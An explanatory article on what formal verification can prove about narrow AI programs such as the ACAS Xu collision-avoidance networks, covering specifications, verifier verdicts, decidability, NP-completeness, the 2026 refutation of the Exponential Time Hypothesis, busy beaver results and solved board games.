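# What formal verification can prove about narrow AI programs, and what a failed proof shows

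## What a program property is, and what counts as a proof of it

Formal verification uses mathematics or exhaustive computation to show that a program has a stated property for every input the statement covers. Testing runs the program on some inputs and inspects the results. Computer scientists developed formal verification for conventional software and hardware, and over the past decade or so they have extended it to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from instructions a person wrote. Interest is greatest where a single wrong output can kill someone. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) lists vehicle control, avionics and medical diagnosis as examples.

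A property is a statement about a program that is either true or false, such as "no input in this range gives an output above 3". A correct proof establishes that the statement is true. Many attempts at proof fail, and a failure is harder to interpret than a success because the property may be false, or it may be true but impossible to prove with the chosen tool, budget or (rarely) mathematical system.

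### A narrow program and an open-ended system

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes readings about the aircraft that carries it (the "ownship") and a nearby aircraft (the "intruder"), and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified avionics hardware could hold it. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, which together need less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a new verification method on a prototype of these networks, and the prototype has been a standard test case in the field since then.

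Each of the 45 networks takes five numbers and returns five numbers. It is a narrow program because it has one defined task, a known set of inputs and outputs, and requirements that someone can write down exactly.

A chatbot that answers medical questions is an open-ended system, because nobody fixes its tasks or surroundings in advance. Recent EU legislation requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. The rule is easy to understand, but turning it into a property would require defining which of all possible texts ask the question and which replies count as disclosure, and nobody has such a definition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes safeNLP, a set of verification problems motivated partly by this rule. The problems concern classifiers with 128 hidden units, which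 receive 30 numbers that summarise a sentence and sort it into one of two classes. Such a classifier could screen the messages that reach a chatbot, but a proof about it would apply only to that narrow program, not to the open-ended chatbot.

### From a requirement to a specification

Even for a narrow program, the first statement of a requirement is usually too loose to prove. The documentation of the verification tool CAISAR gives examples for ACAS Xu: the system should never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is nearby, and it should never output an advisory that may result in a collision. The first requirement doesn't define "nearby" with a number. The second refers to a collision, which is an event in the air that none of the network's five outputs represents. A specification is the requirement rewritten in a formal language, with the exact inputs it covers and the exact outputs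 it allows.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for the ACAS Xu networks. Property 1 sets these conditions on the five inputs:

| Input | Unit | Condition in property 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from ownship to intruder (ρ) | feet | at least 55,947.691 |
| Angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading (θ) | radians | any, from −π to π |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading (ψ) | radians | any, from −π to π |
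| Speed of the ownship (v_own) | feet per second | at least 1,145 |
| Speed of the intruder (v_int) | feet per second | at most 60 |

The input condition is that the intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and moves at no more than about 66 kilometres an hour, while the ownship flies at 1,250 kilometres an hour or more. The output condition is that the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500, where a higher score means a worse rating.

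The networks score every advisory and choose the one with the lowest score, so property 1 only prevents the score for "clear of conflict" from rising above 1,500. A network could satisfy this property everywhere and still tell the aircraft to turn, because another advisory could score lower. This is a small example of the gap between what a specification requires and what it is meant to ensure. A larger one is that most verification work on these networks concerns single outputs rather than whole encounters in flight, as Bak and Tran (2022) note in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

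Property 1 also covers very little of the network's input range. Property 7, the broadest of the ten, allows distances up to 60,760 feet and values up to 1,200 feet per second for both speeds. Property 1 covers about one five-thousandth of those inputs. If the inputs are real numbers, even that fraction contains infinitely many of them.

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, put all properties of this kind into one form:

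x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

Here f is the function the network computes, X is the set of inputs the property covers, and Y is the set of outputs it allows. For property 1, X contains every input that meets the conditions in the table, and Y contains every output whose score for "clear of conflict" is 1,500 or less. An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample, and a single counterexample makes the property false.

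A verifier, meaning a tool that tries to prove or refute a property, usually works by hunting for that counterexample. The field's common file format, VNN-LIB, reflects this. In the syntax that Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) define in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, property 1 would look roughly as follows, in physical units and without the lines that bound the two angles:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input  X real [1,5])
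  (declare-output Y real [1,5]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 55947.691))  ; distance
(assert (>= X[0,3] 1145.0))     ; ownship speed
(assert (<= X[0,4] 60.0))       ; intruder speed
(assert (>  Y[0,0] 1500.0))     ; score, clear of conflict
```

The last line states the opposite of what the engineer wants because the file describes a violation. The verifier checks whether any input makes all the assertions true at once. If no input does, property 1 holds.

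### Local robustness

Property 1 makes sense only for aircraft. Researchers most often study a property that fits any classifier, local robustness: the classifier's answer stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of one given input. The worry behind it is that a slight, deliberate change to an input can flip a network's answer. For an input x₀ with label y₀ and a distance ε, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the formula as

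for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε:  argmaxⱼ f(x′)[j] = y₀

The expression ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. The network computes a score f(x′)[j] for each class j, and argmax picks the class with the highest score. For ACAS Xu, one would pick the lowest instead. If y₀ is the correct label, the property fails for any picture x₀ that the network already misclassifies, because x₀ is itself within the allowed distance. Some definitions require only that the network give the same answer as at x₀, whether or not that answer is correct.

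CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values from 0 to 255. A common choice of ε is 2/255, which lets every value move by up to two steps in either direction. That allows up to 5³⁰⁷² different pictures around a single photograph, a number with more than 2,000 digits, and a person would see no difference between most of them.

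Local robustness is attractive because it can be specified without defining what a cat looks like. "The network gives this label to everything within 2/255 of this picture" is a specification. "The network labels every picture of a cat as a cat" is not, because no formula picks out the pictures of cats. However, each proof of local robustness covers only the surroundings of one input, at one distance. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues found that the answer was stable at a distance of 0.025, but they found a counterexample at 0.05.

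### Testing, exhaustive computation and deduction

A program of two lines is enough to show what a proof adds to a test:

```
def total(x):      # x is a whole number from 0 to 100
    y = 100 - x
    return x + y
```

Suppose the property is "total never returns more than 150". A tester might run the program on 0, 37 and 100 and get 100 each time. These results are encouraging, but the other 98 inputs remain untested.

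Exhaustive computation means running the program on all 101 inputs. Once every run has returned 100, the property is proved, because no input is left that could break it. Deduction proves the property without running the program, because x + (100 − x) equals 100 for any x, and 100 is less than 150. This argument would still hold if x could be a fraction or a number in the billions, when there would be too many cases to run.

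The ACAS Xu networks accept continuous inputs, so nobody can run them on every case. Earlier certification work included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points. Verifiers for neural networks therefore combine the two kinds of proof. Many split the covered region into a finite number of pieces and establish, for each one, a mathematical bound that holds at every point inside it.

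### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A verifier returns one of three verdicts: proved, refuted or unknown. In the competitions, the property file describes a violation, so "unsat" means proved (no input satisfies the description) and "sat" means refuted.

A very simple verifier can produce all three verdicts on the program above. It tracks only the lowest and highest values each variable can take, a technique called interval arithmetic. It starts with x between 0 and 100, then calculates that y also lies between 0 and 100 and that the sum lies between 0 and 200.

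Given the property "total never returns more than 250", this verifier outputs "proved", since 200 is below 250. The interval can't settle "total never returns more than 90", but the verifier can also try a few inputs, and x = 0 returns 100. It then outputs "refuted", with x = 0 as the counterexample. For "total never returns more than 150", it can only output "unknown", because the property is true but the computed range reaches 200. A sum of 200 would require x and y to both be 100, which never happens in the real program because y is 0 when x is 100. This pair is a spurious counterexample, a violation that exists only in the verifier's simplified model. Such a model, which allows everything the program can do and possibly more, is called a relaxation. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the neural-network version of this interval method as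 the verifier of its type that needs the least computation.

A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" for a false property. The interval method is sound because the true results always lie inside the computed range. A verifier is complete if, given enough time and memory, it proves or disproves every property in its class. The interval method is incomplete, as the limit of 150 shows. Running all 101 inputs is both sound and complete for this program.

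A good record does not make a verifier sound, because soundness is a guarantee. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples a network's inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, since a violation may exist where the tool did not search. The organisers counted 559 of its answers as correct and penalised only two, but none of its "unsat" answers is a proof. The field cares enough about soundness that the competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer, while a correct answer earns 10 and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing.

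A "refuted" verdict also needs checking. Liu and colleagues point out that some algorithms report a violation as soon as the computed range extends beyond the allowed set, although the property may hold. The remedy is to ask for a concrete counterexample and run the program on it. When two tools disagree, the competition requires the tool that reported a violation to supply an input that produces one.

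In practice, a complete method can still fail to reach an answer. Katz and colleagues proved that the rules of their method, Reluplex, are sound and complete. When they applied it to property 1, it proved the property for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. A timeout counts as "unknown". A failed proof is an attempt that ends in either "refuted" or "unknown", and what one may conclude from it depends on which.

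### Three meanings of "could not be proved"

When a proof attempt ends in "unknown", people say that the property "could not be proved". They use this phrase for three different situations, which later sections treat separately.

When a verifier returns "unknown", it often means only that this tool did not prove the property, and we learn very little about the network. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier in the 2026 competition, searches briefly for a counterexample, tries a relaxation and then stops. On the ACAS Xu problems it proved 54 properties, while three stronger tools each proved 139. SuperSimple therefore failed to prove at least 85 true properties.

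The phrase can also mean that a proof would take too much computation. Ladner and colleagues report a run of 60,000 local-robustness problems on image classifiers, using one of the strongest verifiers and a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of them, although the builders had trained the classifiers specifically to make robustness provable. More time would settle some of those problems, but nobody can say in general how much. Which proofs take too much computation also changes with the tools. In 2017 the 41 successful proofs of property 1 took a total of about 110 hours of computation. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including the four that had timed out earlier, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

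In the strongest sense, a property is unprovable if no proof of it exists from the chosen axioms, the basic assumptions on which every proof rests. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some true statements are unprovable in this sense. One example concerns a program that derives one consequence after another from a standard set of axioms for arithmetic and halts if it ever derives a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never halts, but by Gödel's result this cannot be proved from those same axioms. A faster computer would not help, but a stronger set of axioms might supply the proof, so a claim that a property is unprovable must name the axioms it refers to.

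Narrow programs seldom raise this last difficulty. When a program has only 101 possible inputs, checking them all either proves or refutes the property. The ACAS Xu networks have infinitely many inputs, but Katz and colleagues proved that for networks of this type, treated as functions of real numbers, and for conditions built from linear inequalities, there is always a finite derivation that ends in a proof or a counterexample. An "unknown" result on property 1 can therefore only be due to the limits of the tool or the computing resources it was given.

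## Judging in advance whether a proof is within reach

Whether a proof is within reach depends partly on the kind of program. No single method can settle every case for programs in general. Methods that settle every case do exist for programs with a fixed amount of memory and for the most common kind of neural network, but they may take too long to be practical.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

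Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever stop. This is the halting problem, and the argument is short. Suppose someone had written a function halts(p, i) that always gives the right answer: true if program p stops on input i, and false if it runs forever. Then anyone could also write this program:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):       # does p stop when given its own text?
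        while True: pass  # then run forever
    else:
        return 0          # otherwise stop at once
```

When contrary runs on its own text, halts gives the wrong answer either way. If halts returns "true", contrary enters an endless loop. If halts returns "false", contrary stops at once. Every candidate for halts therefore fails on at least one input.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what a program computes. Take the property "never returns more than 150", and suppose a tool could decide it for every program. To find out whether some program p stops on an input i, one would write a second program:

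```
def q(x):
    p(i)        # run p on i and ignore the result
    return 200
```

If p runs forever on i, q never returns anything, so it never returns more than 150. If p stops, q returns 200. The tool's verdict on q would therefore reveal whether p stops, and Turing showed that no tool can determine this in every case. The same argument works for any property that depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

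These theorems rule out a tool that accepts every program, always finishes and is never wrong. People sometimes take them to mean that nobody can prove anything interesting about software, but they allow a tool that may answer "unknown" or one that accepts only a restricted class of programs. They also don't prevent a proof about a given program. For example, one line of algebra shows that the program `total` from the previous section never returns more than 150. Arguments that AI alignment is undecidable usually start from Rice's theorem, and they don't prevent a proof about a given program either. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to some questions, such as whether a program stops within 1,000 steps on input 0, which anyone can answer by running the program for 1,000 steps.

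If a program stops, running it long enough proves that it does, but proving that a program never stops takes an argument. Turing's result implies that for any axioms that a computer can list and that prove only true statements, some program runs forever although the axioms can't prove it. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Otherwise, a computer could list all proofs from the axioms, one after another, and for any program it would eventually reach a proof that the program stops or a proof that it doesn't. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

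### Finite memory

Turing's proof needs programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a fixed number of bits, b, and therefore 2ᵇ possible states. Suppose the program receives no further input, and count its position in the code as part of the state. If a state repeats, the program will loop forever. Otherwise it runs out of new states and must stop within 2ᵇ steps, so waiting that long shows whether it halts. For the same reason, it is always possible in principle to run the program on every input.

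The trouble is the size of 2ᵇ, which doubles with every bit.

| Memory | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 |
| 32 bits | about 4.3 billion |
| 160 bits | about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ |
| 1 kilobyte | a number with 2,467 digits |

Port says in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*, an Estonian radio commentary, that 266 yes-or-no choices, or about 33 bytes, have more combinations than the known universe has atoms. The row for 160 bits matches the ACAS Xu networks if a computer stores each of their five inputs as a 32-bit number. Trying every input to one network would take more than 10³¹ years at a billion runs per second.

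The number of states determines how much work a brute-force check takes, but a proof can take far less, as the algebra for total showed. A large number of states therefore means only that the proof must use some regularity in the program to avoid checking them all. If no one can find one, the proof has to check every state.

### Why ReLU networks are decidable

Most networks in verification research are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, plus a constant. For a given input to the network, the unit is "on" and outputs the result if it is positive, and is "off" and outputs 0 otherwise.

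If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear function, and the claim "some input in the region produces a forbidden output" becomes a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming can quickly check whether any input satisfies them all. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so checking every pattern settles whether the property holds. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Practical verifiers avoid checking most of them because many units are always on or always off over a small input region.

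Decidability depends on the type of unit. The sigmoid, an older, S-shaped alternative to the ReLU, has an exponential in its formula. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac and colleagues, 2023) proved that a general decision method for exact properties of sigmoid networks exists if and only if one exists for a problem about real numbers and exponentials that Alfred Tarski posed. That problem was open when the paper was written. Sound tools still prove many properties of sigmoid networks by bounding the curve from above and below, but there may be no method that is guaranteed to always reach an answer.

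### A logic puzzle written as a network

A better method probably couldn't avoid the 2ᴺ patterns for every ReLU network, because a network can encode a hard logic puzzle.

The puzzle is 3-SAT. It consists of variables that are true or false and a list of clauses, each with at most three entries joined by "or". An entry is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Here is a small instance with three variables and three clauses:

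(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (not a or b or not c)

To turn this into a network, let a, b and c be inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not a" then has the value 1 − a. A clause fails only when all its entries are 0, so each clause gets a ReLU that outputs 1 in exactly that case and 0 for every other true-false assignment:

u₁ = max(0, 1 − a − b − c)
u₂ = max(0, a + b − c − 1)
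u₃ = max(0, a − b + c − 1)

These three units aren't enough, because the network also accepts fractions. If a, b and c are all ½, every u is 0 and all the clauses appear to hold, although ½ is neither true nor false. The network therefore needs a part that rewards whole values. For each input x, two more ReLUs compute

d(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x)

which equals 1 when x is 0 or 1 and is smaller everywhere in between. The network's single output is

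y = 3 − u₁ − u₂ − u₃ + d(a) + d(b) + d(c)

The output can never exceed 6, and it reaches 6 only if every clause holds and every input is exactly 0 or 1.

| a | b | c | Result | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | first clause fails | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | second clause fails | 5 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | inputs are not true or false | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | all clauses hold | 6 |

The last row is a counterexample to the property "y stays below 6 for all inputs between 0 and 1", and it is also a solution of the puzzle. If the puzzle had no solution, the property would be true, and proving it would prove that no solution exists. The same construction turns any 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with n inputs and m + 2n ReLUs. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

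### What NP-completeness implies for a verifier

P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is easy to check. It is also NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Whether P equals NP is an open question, but most researchers expect that it does not.

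In 2017, Katz and colleagues published a proof that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in both halves of that proof. One half concerns whether the problem is in NP. The on-off pattern of the ReLUs works as a certificate because it takes one bit per unit, and linear programming can then check whether a counterexample fits the pattern. The counterexample itself is harder to use as a certificate because it consists of real numbers, and it isn't evident that a short one always exists. The other half encodes 3-SAT in a network, which must force its inputs to stand for true or false.

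Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer, like the small one for a, b and c, and for networks whose weights and constants take only three different values, one of them zero. So an engineer can't avoid the worst case just by choosing a shallow network or rounding its weights.

NP-completeness concerns the search for a counterexample, whereas a proof must show that none exists. A counterexample is a short certificate that a property is false, but no known kind of short certificate works for every true property. If the classes NP and coNP differ, as most researchers believe (coNP contains the same problems with "yes" and "no" exchanged), then in any quickly checkable proof format, the shortest proofs of some true properties of ReLU networks grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size. No verifier could write out such proofs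 in a reasonable time, even though the properties are true and decidable.

All of this describes the worst case, and a given network may be much easier to verify. The same is true of logic puzzles. According to lecture notes from MIT, solvers often handle them very efficiently in practice, though some practical instances still take exponential time. The best tools now settle all the standard problems about the ACAS Xu networks, even though the number of patterns makes those networks look hopeless. NP-completeness is a good reason not to expect a tool that always succeeds, but it doesn't justify giving up on a particular network.

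### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness doesn't predict how long the worst case takes. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT, but an algorithm might still be much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments to the n variables. For most of the past three decades, researchers have dealt with this by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) steps, so the exponent is always at least some fixed fraction of n.

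The evidence that 3-SAT is hard was mostly that people had tried and failed to solve it quickly. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, observed that after more than 50 years the best worst-case algorithms barely improved on brute force. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026) lists the record as of August 2026, a randomised algorithm that takes about 1.307ⁿ steps. That is still exponential growth, but for 100 variables it means roughly 4 × 10¹¹ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for brute force.

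In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. OpenAI's paper has the title *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false*, and Anthropic's is *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n it falls below εn for any fixed ε, which is enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's proof also passed the proof checker Lean. The checked version has a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes ETH.

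The new algorithms don't help someone who has to verify a network. For a million variables, log n is about 20 (in base 2), √(log n) is about 4.5 and log log n is about 4.3. The last two factors nearly cancel, and the constant hidden in the O is large. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how many variables a puzzle must have before Anthropic's algorithm beats older ones. After several improvements, the estimated number for general 3-SAT has more than two billion digits. Majdoddin also proved that a broad class of similar algorithms can't gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

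The refutation does change the status of many theorems of the form "if ETH holds, no algorithm for this problem is faster than a given bound". These theorems remain valid as conditional statements, but their condition is false, so they no longer support the lower bound. This also affects network verification. The encoding of 3-SAT turns n variables and m clauses into m + 2n ReLUs. Under ETH, this implied that no verifier could settle every network with N ReLUs in 2^o(N) steps, but the encoding no longer supports that conclusion.

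A slightly weaker conclusion can take its place. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(n^(1−ε))) steps. The new algorithms are consistent with it, because their exponent is smaller than n by less than any fixed power of n. Brunner and colleagues also give a general rule for extending the hypothesis from 3-SAT to other problems. If the hypothesis holds, applying this rule to the ReLU encoding excludes any verifier that settles every network in 2^O(N^(1−ε)) steps. For anyone planning a proof, that worst case is as bad as the old one. But the hypothesis is still only a conjecture, and another conjecture of the same kind has just failed.

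The new speed-up also does not automatically carry over from 3-SAT to network verification. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, showed that it applies to every problem in NP, but with n replaced by the time needed to check a certificate. For a fully connected network with N units in a few layers, reading the weights alone takes on the order of N² steps. An exponent slightly below N² is much worse than the exponent of N from trying all on-off patterns. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports a similar obstacle for several graph problems in which the solution must be connected and the natural translation into logic needs too many variables.

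The refutation doesn't affect NP-completeness, which is a proved relation between problems and doesn't depend on ETH. It also leaves P versus NP open, since the new running time is still far from polynomial. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes a second AI result, a November 2026 proof of Valiant's conjecture, which is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. That proof doesn't settle P versus NP either.

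### Tiny programs that nobody can predict

A program can be hard to judge even if it is small enough to read in full. Turing machines are a good test case because they are about the simplest programs there are. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, following a table of rules. With five states and two symbols, the table has only ten entries. Because the tape is endless, the argument from finite memory doesn't apply.

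The busy beaver problem asks how long a machine with a given number of states can run on an empty tape before it stops. Answering it requires deciding whether each machine of that size stops at all. The bbchallenge collaboration, an online group of mostly amateur researchers, did this for five states in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) reports that the longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. There are about 17 trillion possible five-state machines, but many are duplicates or differ only in rules they never use, which left 181,385,789 to examine. The proof establishes whether each of these stops or runs forever, and the proof assistant Coq checked every step of the proof. General-purpose methods handled nearly all the machines, but about a dozen needed individual proofs.

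This result gives a method for deciding whether any given five-state machine stops, which is to run it for 47,176,870 steps. If it is still running after that, it will run forever. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for every number of states, but not a method limited to five.

With six states, running the machines is no longer a realistic way to find the answer. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys found a six-state machine that does stop, but only after more steps than a tower of exponents 2^(2^(2^…)) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. There is also Antihydra, a six-state machine that stops exactly if the following program does:

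```
n, c = 8, 0
while c >= 0:
    if n % 2 == 0: c = c + 2    # n is even
    else:          c = c - 1    # n is odd
    n = n + n // 2              # one and a half times n, rounded down
```

In Antihydra, n takes the values 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on, and c goes up by two for each even value and down by one for each odd value. The program stops only if c falls below zero, which happens if the odd values ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If even and odd came up like heads and tails, c would be near 500 after 1,000 rounds, and the chance of it ever falling below zero after that would be less than one in 10¹⁰⁰. So Antihydra almost certainly runs forever. But the values aren't random, and a proof would have to show that this particular sequence never drifts too far towards odd numbers. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly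 halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. The program's rules are fully known, so the difficulty is purely mathematical, and when the paper on the five-state proof appeared in 2025, nobody knew how to settle the question.

The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) can't settle the behaviour of certain somewhat larger machines. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) constructed one with 7,910 states in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, under an assumption somewhat stronger than the consistency of ZFC. Others have since built machines with fewer than 650 states that search directly for a contradiction in ZFC. Like the similar program for arithmetic in the previous section, such a machine never stops if ZFC is consistent, but ZFC can't prove that it never stops.

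Machines like these are curiosities to an engineer. A controller that reads five numbers and returns five contains no unbounded search for contradictions, and its developers chose its structure to make it behave regularly. In practical work too, though, a program's length is a bad guide to how hard a proof will be. Loops without a fixed limit matter far more, especially when the exit depends on the arithmetic of a number that keeps growing.

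### A checklist for estimating feasibility

1. Does every loop have a fixed limit, and is the memory bounded? If so, the property is decidable and only cost can stand in the way. If not, look for a quantity that shrinks on every pass through the loop or a condition that stays true throughout. Without either, a proof may take new mathematics.

2. How many cases would brute force need? At a million runs per second, a computer gets through about 86 billion in a day. Below that number, run them all.

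3. For a neural network, what units does it contain, and how many can switch between on and off within the input region? Interval arithmetic gives a quick upper limit on the second number. Twenty such ReLUs leave at most about a million patterns, which is manageable. With thousands, success depends on how much the verifier can rule out at once.

4. Does any tool support both the network and the specification? Coverage varies. Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, as handling convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks and many types of unit, and its team entered every benchmark. ACT, another entrant, took part in only 14.

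5. Has anyone proved a similar property of a similar program? The competition's problems are a useful yardstick because each comes with a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark add up to at most six hours. If the strongest tools fail on a smaller version of the problem, a larger one will probably fail too.

6. Would the proof settle a known open problem? If so, check the current status of that problem before giving up. ETH stood for 27 years and fell eleven weeks after the August 2026 entry that still listed it as an obstacle to faster algorithms.

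7. What happens on a small trial? Search for a counterexample first, since a false property has no proof. Then try the proof on a small part of the input region and enlarge it step by step. If the running time doubles when the region doubles, the full proof is a matter of budget. If it grows tenfold each time, the attempt will probably end in "unknown", and it is better to narrow the property or simplify the program before spending the computation.

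## Proofs for game programs and ordinary software

Board games suit exhaustive computation because their rules are exact, they have finitely many positions, and a property such as "the first player can always avoid losing" is precise. Ordinary software usually has too many inputs for this method, so proofs about it rely on deduction.

### Solving a game from the end

In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A computer can solve this game by working backward from the end. With no counters left, the player to move has lost. With one, two or three, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four, every move leaves the opponent a winning pile, so the player to move loses. The computer can work out the result for each larger pile using only the results for smaller ones.

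Researchers build endgame databases for checkers and chess in the same way. They label the positions where the game is over, then the positions one move earlier, and so on. When they can label no more positions, the rest are draws, because neither side can force a win.

### Checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to label one by one. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues began trying to solve the game in 1989, and in 2007 they announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that it is a draw if neither player makes a mistake.

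The endgame database covers every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion in all, compressed into 237 gigabytes. A forward search started from the opening position and followed lines of play until they reached a position in the database.

The forward search could skip most of the game. To prove that Black can at least draw, it has to find only one good move for each Black turn, but it must consider every reply by White. Suppose players always had eight moves to choose from and a game lasted ten turns, five for each player. There would be 8¹⁰ lines of play, or about a billion, but a proof for Black would cover only 8⁵, or 32,768. A second proof has to show that White can also at least draw. The whole project took around 10¹⁴ calculations, a tiny fraction of the number of positions.

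The team also used scores from Chinook, its checkers program, to choose which lines to search first. These scores are estimates and can be wrong. The team first built a provisional proof by treating very high scores as wins and very low ones as losses, then raised the threshold step by step until the proof no longer relied on any estimates. The final result therefore doesn't depend on the scores being right, though bad ones could slow the search.

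Nobody can read 10¹⁴ steps, and the team didn't store them all because the full proof would have filled tens of terabytes. They kept the top of the search tree, about ten million positions. Anyone who follows a line beyond that point has to wait a couple of minutes for the solver to recompute the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that a wrong value 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not affect the answer, because it would have to carry through the players' choices at every level above it. This argument is convincing for a stray hardware fault, but less so for a mistake in the code that generates legal moves, which could affect every level at once.

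A proof assistant can remove that doubt for small cases. In 2005 Joe Hurd used one to construct chess endgame databases that provably follow from a formal statement of the rules. The method handled all endgames with four pieces and no pawns.

### Later solutions, and what they guarantee

In *Othello is Solved* (2023), Hiroki Takizawa announced that Othello is also a draw with perfect play. Othello has roughly 10²⁸ positions, but every move fills a square, so a game lasts at most 60 moves and a search can reach the end of the game without a database. Takizawa used a modified version of Edax, an existing Othello program, for much of the search.

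Chess remains unsolved from its opening position of 32 pieces. The Syzygy tables, complete for up to seven pieces since 2018, cover about 424 trillion positions, but exclude those in which a player may still castle. Whether a position is a win can depend on the exact rules. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, yet some forced wins take much longer, including one of 549 moves. Some older tables ignore this rule and list such positions as wins, while the Syzygy tables account for it.

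Researchers have known since 1988 that the first player can force a win in Connect Four. In 2025 Markus Böck computed a table with the result of every position that can arise, about 4.5 trillion in all. The table is 89.6 gigabytes and took 47 hours to compute on one processor core.

Knowing who wins a game under perfect play is different from having a program that never errs. The board game Hex is an extreme example. It can't end in a draw, and an extra piece never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then win by using that strategy, which is a contradiction. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy on a board of any size, but the proof doesn't specify any of its moves.

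The checkers proof supplies moves, and a program that follows them from the opening position never loses. It may only draw against an opponent who blunders, because the proof only had to show that it doesn't lose. The guarantee also depends on the software looking up the right entry and playing the move it finds. A program that plays very well without consulting the proof gets no guarantee from it.

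### Go

Go's rules are as exact as those of checkers, but the full board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Researchers have solved the game only on small boards, such as 5 × 5. The strongest programs search some of the continuations, using neural networks to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. KataGo, an open-source program of this kind, is far stronger than any human professional.

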